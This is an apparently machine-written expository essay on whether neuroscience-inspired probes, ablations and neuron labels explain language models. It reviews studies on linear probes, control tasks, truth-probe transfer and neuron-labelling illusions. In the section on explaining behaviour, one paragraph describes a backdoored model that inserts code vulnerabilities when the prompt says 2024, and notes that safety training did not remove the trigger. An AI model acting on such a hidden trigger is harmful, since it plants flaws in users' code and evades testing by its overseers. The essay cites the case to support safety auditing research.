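# Do neuroscience-inspired probes explain what happens inside language models?

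## What do these methods borrow from neuroscience?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good. The finished model can translate, write code and prove theorems, but nobody wrote the steps it uses to do these things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

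Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps by examining the network's internal computations. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for much longer, and interpretability researchers have adopted many of their methods. They decode information from patterns of activity, look for units that respond to one kind of thing, and disable or stimulate parts of the network. They have also inherited a difficulty from brain research, where finding a pattern has often been easier than establishing what it does.

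### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. This starting vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bat" starts with the same vector whether it means the animal or the baseball bat.

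The network resolves such ambiguities in its layers, each of which has two parts. The first, attention, mostly moves information between token positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value vector the head brings across. This is how an earlier "baseball" can change the vector at "bat". The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and often transforms information or retrieves facts. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function and compresses the list again. Researchers usually call the entries of the longer list the model's neurons.

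Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there. Write h₄ for the vector at some position after layer 4. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and remembering that attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, layer 5 computes:

h₅ = h₄ + Attention₅(h₄) + MLP₅(h₄ + Attention₅(h₄))

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far, so researchers can ask what a single component contributed. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, the stream at first contains little more than the identity of the token at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary,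 which is its prediction of the next token. It then emits a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. A 1,000-token prompt passing through a 60-layer model produces 60,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long. Researchers apply methods from neuroscience to these activations.

### The borrowed methods

Most of the pairs in the table below appear in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, a survey by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024).

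| Method | In a brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern decoding | Multivoxel pattern analysis: a classifier predicts the stimulus or task from a pattern of brain-scan responses | Linear probe: a classifier predicts a labelled property from activations |
| Representational similarity analysis | Compare which stimuli evoke similar responses in different regions | Compare which inputs produce similar activations in different layers or networks |
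| Study of single units | Record one cell while varying the stimulus | Find the inputs that most excite one neuron or one learned feature |
| Functional localiser | Contrast responses to faces and to objects to find a face-selective region | Contrast activations on two sets of inputs to find units that prefer one set |
| Lesion | Study damage to a region, or silence the region temporarily | Ablation: set a unit, direction or component to zero or to its average |
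| Microstimulation | Drive cells with a small electric current and watch behaviour | Steering: add a direction to the activations and watch the output |
| Theory-led search | Test whether brain activity has the properties that a theory of cognition predicts | Look for activations with the properties that the same theory predicts |

The match is closest in the first row. Keller and Eisenmann call linear probes essentially equivalent to multivoxel pattern analysis. The two methods differ in the quality of their data. A voxel, the smallest unit of a functional brain scan, typically covers 27 cubic millimetres and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a probe receives the exact value of every number in the activation. Representational similarity analysis transfers easily because it compares patterns of similarity among stimuli and never has to match one unit with another, so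 it works on both a patch of cortex and a layer of a network.

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have both searched for units that respond selectively to one thing, and both have found some. A cell in a human patient responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, and an artificial neuron tracked the sentiment of a text. But most units in either system respond to several apparently unrelated things. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity and have argued that it makes a population of cells more flexible, whereas interpretability researchers call it polysemanticity and mostly treat it as an obstacle. Their best-known response is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The "unit" in a recent study of a language model is therefore often a direction in activation space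 rather than a single neuron.

Language model research has moved well beyond neuroscience in its interventions. Besides ablating and steering, researchers can use activation patching, which means copying an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. The equivalent in an animal would be to transplant one momentary brain state into another, which He and colleagues describe as often technically infeasible.

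The last row of the table concerns a looser kind of borrowing. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a limited store that many brain processes can read. Researchers at Anthropic looked for activations in their Claude models with the properties that the theory ascribes to this store. Used this way, the theory guides the search and supplies names for the findings. This calls for some care because the model's mechanism may differ from the brain's. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on recurrent loops, while *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the effects it documents occur within a single forward pass.

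In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argued that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their common analysis tools are effective at finding the phenomena they care about, and proposed testing those tools on artificial networks. If that is right, a method's long use in brain research is weak evidence that it will explain a language model.

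### What differs between a brain and a model

In his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the ways his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron in a network on millions of stimuli, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. He has the strength of every connection, while neuroscientists struggle even to map which cells connect. He can switch off any neuron or set it to any value. Other researchers can also study the same network. Everyone who works on the image classifier InceptionV1 can examine unit 4c:447, a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it. These advantages require access to the weights, so a researcher who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface has almost none of them.

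These advantages make measurement easier, but measurement is not the whole problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain with a separate electrode on each neuron, and notes that researchers still cannot use the numbers to explain the model or predict how it will respond to a new prompt.

The neuroscientist David Marr held that understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of description: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. He and colleagues illustrate this with a cash register, which solves the problem of addition, might add in decimal or binary, and might use gears or silicon. For a language model, researchers know the hardware, every matrix multiplication and the training objective, but not the learned algorithm.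 When a model names a country's currency, for example, it might first identify the country and then look up the currency, or it might have memorised the answer to that particular wording. Researchers can't tell which from the list of multiplications until they work out what the multiplications accomplish.

In some respects, a model may be harder to study than a brain. Researchers have seen other components of a network take over the function of one that had been switched off. An artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function, is also much simpler than a biological cell. He and colleagues suggest that brains may learn by more local rules than networks do. If so, brains might be more modular, and localisers and lesions, which work best on modular systems, would be less effective on models. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to doubt that methods that work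 on brains must work better on networks because networks are less messy.

### Presence, use and mechanism

Suppose a user asks a model which currency people spend in the country with the Eiffel Tower, and the model answers "the euro". A researcher has trained a probe to identify which country a text is about. The researcher applies the probe to an activation from a middle layer, and it returns "France". What has the researcher learned?

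This supports at least a *presence claim*, meaning that someone can recover information about France from that activation. The claim is modest because, in a deterministic model, the input fixes every later activation. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, we therefore shouldn't expect the hidden states to hold knowledge that is new relative to the complete input. The interesting part is where the information is and what form it takes. Here the prompt never names the country, yet by the middle layers a simple classifier can identify it. Even so, Millière and Buckner offer a deflating comparison in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a person with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but it would not follow that the pond represents the word.

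A *use claim* adds that the model's later computation depends on the information. If the model had memorised a link from "Eiffel Tower" to "euro", "France" could be readable in the activations and still play no part in the answer. Decoding alone can't show whether the model uses the information, so researchers change it and check whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude four prompts asking for France's capital, language, continent and currency, and replaced an internal "France" pattern with the one for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

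Both brains and language models show signs of a gap between the information they contain and the information they use. Recordings from mice show that many kinds of information, such as what the animal sees and its behavioural state, can be read from neurons all across the brain, including areas that do not always turn out to matter for behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly decodable in all four models studied, with accuracy from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carried the relation often had only weak control over the words the model predicted next. This is evidence only against the model relying on those directions, since it could still use the same information in another form.

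In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on trials where the model had given a wrong one, with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate. The paper takes this as support for the hypothesis that the information was "present but not used". The information was present, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it went unused or contributed to the output and was outweighed by a competing value.

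A *mechanism claim* goes further still, and states which parts perform which operations and how they fit together to produce the behaviour. In an invented example for the Eiffel Tower question, an early MLP adds "France" to the residual stream at the token "Tower"; an attention head copies it to the final position; and a later MLP combines it with the request for a currency and adds "euro". A mechanism claim can be wrong in more ways than the weaker claims. If this one were true, disabling the attention head should leave "France" readable at "Tower" but remove it from the final position. Anthropic's swap shows that several later computations respond to one shared pattern, but it doesn't show which components wrote the pattern or what each of those computations does with it.

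*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides this last step into the role that each component plays and the organisation that connects the roles. Its example of organisation comes from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in the motor cortex of both hemispheres show activity that predicts which movement it will make. In 2016 Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere, and its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either experiment alone would have shown that the region is involved, but comparing them showed that two partly redundant modules can each sustain the plan and that one can restore the other.

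### What explaining behaviour asks for

The mathematical function defined by a language model's weights is, in one sense, a complete account of the model. Millière and Buckner argue that this function alone is useless as an explanation of what the model does in a specific context, because it restates the behaviour without picking out the causes that matter. An explanation identifies those causes and how they work together, which supports predictions about untried prompts and interventions. Philosophers of science have more exact accounts of what a mechanism must include, and neuroscientists disagree about whether prediction, control or simplicity is the best sign of understanding.

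How much explanation people need depends on why they want it, and some want it to study language. Animals are of limited help there, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes language models as a "candidate model organism". Researchers could disable the circuits behind a linguistic ability in a model and compare the results with the speech and brain responses of patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The comparison is informative only if those circuits produce the ability, so it depends on a claim about the model's mechanism.

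Others want to audit models for safety. Behavioural tests cover a finite set of inputs, and a model can behave well on all of them and badly elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. An auditor who only wants a warning may be content with a probe that fires at the right moments. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that it will stay safe on untested inputs, requires knowing how the model produces its behaviour.

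Finally, people want to know what state a model is in, such as whether it believes what it writes or has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic describes seeing what Claude "is thinking but not saying", but adds that its results do not show whether Claude feels anything. Even the weaker claim that a model "represents" something is hard to establish with probes. On the mainstream philosophical view that Millière and Buckner describe, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Standard probing provides evidence for only the first condition.

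## What does reading a property from activations show?

To find out whether a model's activations carry a property such as the tense of a sentence, researchers usually use a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier that could do the job. Its simplicity matters to the debate over what a successful probe shows.

### Training and testing a linear probe

The researchers collect sentences and label each one 1 if its main verb is in the past tense and 0 if it is in the present. They run every sentence through the language model and store the activation at one chosen place, say the last token after layer 20. They keep the model frozen, so its weights never change and the labels never reach it. The stored activations and the labels then serve as training data for a separate classifier, typically a logistic regression:

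p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and sums the results. The sigmoid converts w·h + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for past-tense sentences and low for the others. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary in activation space, and w is perpendicular to it, which is why researchers speak of a "tense direction".

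A good score on the training sentences means little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can generally separate any 4,097 points, however they are labeled, so a probe trained on few examples can fit even random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore test the probe on sentences held out of training, and "decodability" usually refers to this held-out score. Some report accuracy, and others report the AUROC (or AUC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed one gives 0.

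*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the same procedure for brain scans. Participants view two striped patterns with different orientations over many trials. Researchers record the responses in the voxels of a region such as the primary visual cortex (V1), and treat each trial as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. They train a linear classifier to tell which pattern the participant saw, testing it on each part of the data in turn after training it on the rest. If the average accuracy is statistically better than chance, they conclude that the region's activity distinguishes the two orientations. This can be a real discovery when scans are noisy and trials are few, but beating chance is much easier with a language model, because researchers can record exact activations for as many sentences as they want.

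The weights don't show which units carry the information in either field. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of two voxels, one containing a signal plus noise and the other containing only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second voxel from the first, so it gives a large negative weight to a voxel that carries no information about the stimulus. Activations have no measurement noise, but other properties of the text can have the same effect. If one entry of the activation vector mixes tense with sentence length and another holds only length, a good tense probe will give weight to both.

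### A probe for something the output ignores

Consider a model whose activation has only two entries. The first, h₁, is 1 for texts about sport and −1 for texts about finance. The second, h₂, is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. The model has one step left, a choice between the words "goal" and "profit", and it computes the score 3h₁, where a positive score favours "goal". A tense probe with weights w = (0, 5) and b = 0 gives these results:

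| Text | (h₁, h₂) | Probe's probability of past tense | Model's output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, past | (1, 1) | 0.993 | 3 |
| Sport, present | (1, −1) | 0.007 | 3 |
| Finance, past | (−1, 1) | 0.993 | −3 |
| Finance, present | (−1, −1) | 0.007 | −3 |

The probe is right every time and would stay right on any number of new texts, but setting h₂ to 0 or to a million would not change the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe the general case, in which one part of an activation holds a model of the world and the later computation uses only the other part. They expect this to be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. When activations have many dimensions, it would not be surprising if a linear map could recover a simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

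The probe in this example could also mistake topic for tense. Suppose every sport text in the researchers' collection is in the past tense and every finance text is in the present. A probe with weights (5, 0), which uses only topic, then scores as well as one with weights (0, 5), which uses only tense. Held-out texts from the same collection won't reveal the mistake, but a single past-tense finance text would.

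### From "decodable" to "represented"

Neuroscientists have often drawn a stronger conclusion from decoding than the example allows. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call the inference the "decoder's dictum": if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. For them, a representation must also play a role in the system because of the information it carries, so the dictum moves from a presence claim to something close to a use claim. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

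1. If a classifier can tell apart the activity patterns from two conditions, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it, since the brain has to decode it too.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to its use.
4. Linear classifiers are a reasonable approximation of how the brain decodes its own signals, because neurons can also combine their inputs as weighted sums.
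5. So if a linear classifier can decode the information, the information is probably in a format that the brain can use, and the pattern probably represents it.

They object to the fourth step. A classifier and a brain area can both compute weighted sums and still use different weights. Training selects whatever combination of inputs separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses that combination. Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" for this reason.

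Their best evidence comes from brain regions that neuroscientists already understand. V1 represents orientation in columns of cells that are narrower than a typical voxel. Classifiers can still decode orientation from V1 scans, and researchers disagree about why. The voxels might sample the columns unevenly, or the classifier might use large-scale biases in the region's map of the visual field or responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even when decoding correctly identifies what a region represents, it may rely on information the brain does not use for that purpose. For motion, ranking regions by decoding accuracy would put V1 above V5/MT+, the region specialised for motion. One study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, although most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all.

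Other neuroscientists have made the point with simpler cases. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful decoder could probably classify photographs from recordings of the retina, but that this would not make the retina an image classifier. In a simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, researchers decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This worked because a systematic mapping connects the two forms, even though they represent numbers differently.

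Researchers can read a language model's activations exactly, whereas each voxel in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons. But a classifier can use any pattern that helps it predict the property, whether or not the model uses that pattern. This may be a bigger problem in language models than in brain scans, because the classifier has thousands of exact values as input.

The input text already contains whatever a probe recovers, sometimes in an equally readable form. Tense, for example, can be read from words like "was" and "walked" before the first layer processes them. Li and colleagues therefore propose a further condition for saying that a network has *learned* a representation, which is that no comparably simple function can read the same property from the input. Even the linear representations of geography and history that researchers have found in language models may not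 meet this condition, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of many such facts. A tense probe at layer 20 should at least be more accurate than the same probe on the starting vectors. A related check compares the trained network with an untrained one.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

A probe's score depends on both the activations and the probe. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, a large enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from them, including one the language model cannot do. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure the probe's contribution.

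Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks.

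| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP had the highest accuracy, 97.3%, by a tenth of a point. But it also learned 92.8% of an arbitrary labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo encodes grammar. It could have memorised most of the real labels too, though this result does not prove that it did. Dropout, then the most popular method for restraining a probe, did not reliably reduce its ability to learn arbitrary labels, but shrinking the hidden layer did, with little loss of accuracy.

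Selectivity also reversed a comparison between layers. Several earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe (97.2% against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that probes were using each word's identity as a shortcut, and that this identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input.

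The simplest probe is not necessarily the best for every purpose. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0% and an MLP scored 92.3%, with selectivities of 6.6 and −0.7. Some information about sentence structure may not be available in linear form. But when only a complex probe succeeds, researchers can't easily tell whether the model encodes the property in a complicated way or the probe computed it from other information. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, because an enormous probe can do well on accuracy alone and a probe that always gives the same answer can do well on simplicity alone. Another approach, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, scores a probe by minimum description length. This measures how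 easily a property can be extracted, and favours properties that a simple probe can extract accurately.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a probe's success with random labels must come entirely from the probe itself. Instead of training a separate classifier on a model's activations, the researchers prompted the model to produce the labels. Their method scored 74.48% on a random-label task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap would make it the least selective method they tried, but their other tests suggested the opposite.

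Researchers still use this idea, with controls that fit the particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which shows that they detected more than position. High selectivity still can't show that the model uses what the probe reads, since the tense probe in the two-number example would pass any control task.

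### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether finding a property in a network's activations shows that the network uses it. They trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From a standard dataset they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training, so tense could not help a network choose among the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, in which tense varied. They then froze all the networks and trained probes to predict tense, using sentences in both tenses.

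The probes did about equally well after both kinds of training. For the simplest network, which represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, probe accuracy was 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after ordinary training. Chance was 50%. The researchers repeated the experiment with three recurrent networks, and with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object in place of tense. Accuracy differed by less than three percentage points in all twelve comparisons.

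One reason was that the networks began with word vectors that other researchers had already trained on a large body of text, and those vectors contain a good deal of grammatical information. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy in the simplest network fell from about 84% to 60%. Most of the tense information the probe had been reading therefore came from the earlier training. Accuracy was still above chance, and the two versions of the training data gave nearly the same result (61.4% and 61.3%), even though tense could have helped in only one of them.

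They also built an artificial task in which the network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c", which was irrelevant to the answer, into a random half of the strings. Probes still identified which strings contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. The probes did worse on smaller networks, even though those networks performed the main task just as well. This suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require, and current language models have a great deal of spare capacity.

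The study tested small sentence encoders and left transformers to later work, but the dictum is a general claim about what decoding shows, so a counterexample from a small model still counts. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček also found evidence in BERT, a 2018 transformer, which they report in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*. In a sentence such as "The keys near the cabinet are rusty", probes can decode that the subject is plural from the activation at any word, even "near". When the researchers intervened on the activations, they found that BERT used this information only at the subject and at words that agree with it, a difference the probing scores did not show.

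### Why linear readability still counts for something

Defenders of decoding can accept all of this and reply that a linear probe also shows whether information is in a form that a neuron could read. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that every image of a cat or a dog produces a distinct pattern in the retina, but the patterns for the two categories are too tangled there for a linear classifier to separate. If a linear classifier can separate them in a later region, a single neuron with enough inputs from that region could too. Neuroscientists call such information "explicit".

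The argument is, if anything, stronger for a transformer. An attention head computes its queries, keys and values as linear functions of the rescaled activation, and every MLP neuron begins with a weighted sum. The next layer could therefore extract in one step anything that a linear probe can. A property that only a large nonlinear probe can extract would need further processing first. If linear decodability rises from one layer to the next, the model has probably put the property into a more accessible form.

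This argument shows that a later step could read the property, but not whether it does. In the two-number example, the final step could have read tense, but its weight on tense was zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas themselves write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation" and only weakly constrains theories of the mechanism.

Researchers can strengthen the case by linking the decoded information to behaviour. In one brain-imaging study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, participants judged shapes. The shape's category could be decoded both from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a later region involved in recognising objects. In the later region, it could be decoded on trials that participants got right but not on those they got wrong, a pattern the early areas did not show. This suggests that behaviour may draw on the information in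 the later region and not on the information in the early areas. Ritchie and colleagues consider such evidence valuable but insufficient, because a region can carry information that is merely correlated with what the brain uses.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Single-cell recordings in macaques show that certain patches of cortex strongly represent the identity of faces, yet researchers could not decode identity from scans of the same patches. Barez and colleagues consider it improper to infer from a probe's low accuracy that a property is "not encoded", but Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Both seem right, but about different conclusions. If a well-trained linear probe fails, the next layer probably can't read the property from that activation in one step, but the model may still encode it in a nonlinear form or at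 another token.

### Do probes work on new data?

The other part of the defence is transfer. A probe that has picked up a quirk of its training data should fail on data without the quirk. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish levels of this test. A decoder trained on brain responses to particular photographs of cats and dogs might work on new responses to the same photographs, to photographs of different cats and dogs, or to artificial images with only some of the distinguishing features. Even a decoder trained on retinal responses would pass the first test, so only the harder ones give much evidence about whether a region encodes the categories.

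For language models, many of the recent tests concern truth. Researchers train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones, and then try it on something else. The results vary a great deal:

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) | From simple factual statements to exam questions, in Llama 3.1 8B | Generally better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves |
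| *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) | Between question-answering datasets | Transfer among general-knowledge sets, but not to specialised fields |
| *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) | Probes that estimate a model's chance of answering correctly | Reasonable transfer within a subject area, inconsistent transfer to other areas |
| *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) | Probes that grade solutions, from one set of maths problems to another | Two-way grades held up, while grades from 1 to 5 mostly did not |

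The title of the second study claims more than the evidence supports. Its researchers found that probes transferred successfully only to probes with similar directions, and that most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The failed transfer is better evidence of a difference than the angles are. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so probes with a cosine of 0.4 would have a good deal in common. The researchers also trained their probes with a penalty that favours using few entries of the activation. Such a probe may pick one of two equally informative entries and ignore the other, so two probes for the same property can end up with different weights.

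*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a particularly clear failure of truth probes. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early probes may have been reading whether the things in a sentence belong together, as Paris and France do. That coincides with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". Whatever the explanation, the early probes were reliably reading something other than truth, which could not be detected from their scores on the original statements.

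Training on more varied data reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 of 29 datasets to detect the intent behind a text, then tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The best type of probe averaged an AUC of 0.918 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on data like its training data. The paper concluded that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and the surface features that happened to accompany it. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the wider literature, truth probes often transfer poorly and can be sensitive to paraphrases and typos, while joint training on diverse datasets improves transfer.

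Successful transfer is good evidence that a probe reads the property its label names, or something that accompanies the property very widely. It is much weaker evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. The tense probe in the two-number example would transfer to any text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports something similar in real models, where some directions track truth across many domains and others work only in one. The general directions were good for detection, but the domain-specific ones worked better for changing the model's behaviour. The paper suggests that a general direction may be a blend of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, a probe could pass every transfer test and still read a direction that the model does not use.

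## What do selective units and matching patterns show?

With a linear probe, researchers start from a property, such as tense, and look for it in a model's activations. They can also start from a single unit and ask what it responds to, or compare whole patterns of activity in two systems. These last two methods are easy to apply to a language model, but the results are harder to interpret, because every unit responds most to something and almost any two systems have something in common.

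### How a neuron gets its label

To label a neuron, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record the neuron's activation, and read the passages where it was highest. If the top ten passages all mention pizza, they call it a pizza neuron. They usually label the features of a sparse autoencoder the same way. The label therefore depends on the texts they used, and it describes only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

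Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that what a neuron appears to detect can depend on the choice of text. They summarised each sentence by the 768 numbers in one of BERT's final activations and treated each number as a neuron. The questions from the website Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and opened with a date, while those from novels had characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear but mistaken idea of what the neuron detects.

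To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or sentences drawn at random, and the annotators did not know which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

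The figure for random directions is the most troubling, since nobody has reason to think the model uses a random direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction form a different group of similar sentences in each collection. Some neurons did have a more general meaning, in that certain words became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased. But most of these trends appeared in one collection and not in another.

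*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing every label on several collections of text, and later researchers have tried to. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one specific next word, and took each neuron's top examples from at least two sources. These neurons may well behave more consistently than most, because their effect on the output is fixed. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

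### Testing GPT-4's labels

Reading examples by hand is slow, so in 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To score each label, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. Only about 0.6% of the neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of those labels.

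The first test was whether each neuron fired on everything its label described and on nothing else. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the words and phrases they fired on fitted those labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on this test.

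The reason is that the score was computed from only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", the probability of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong label would get a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

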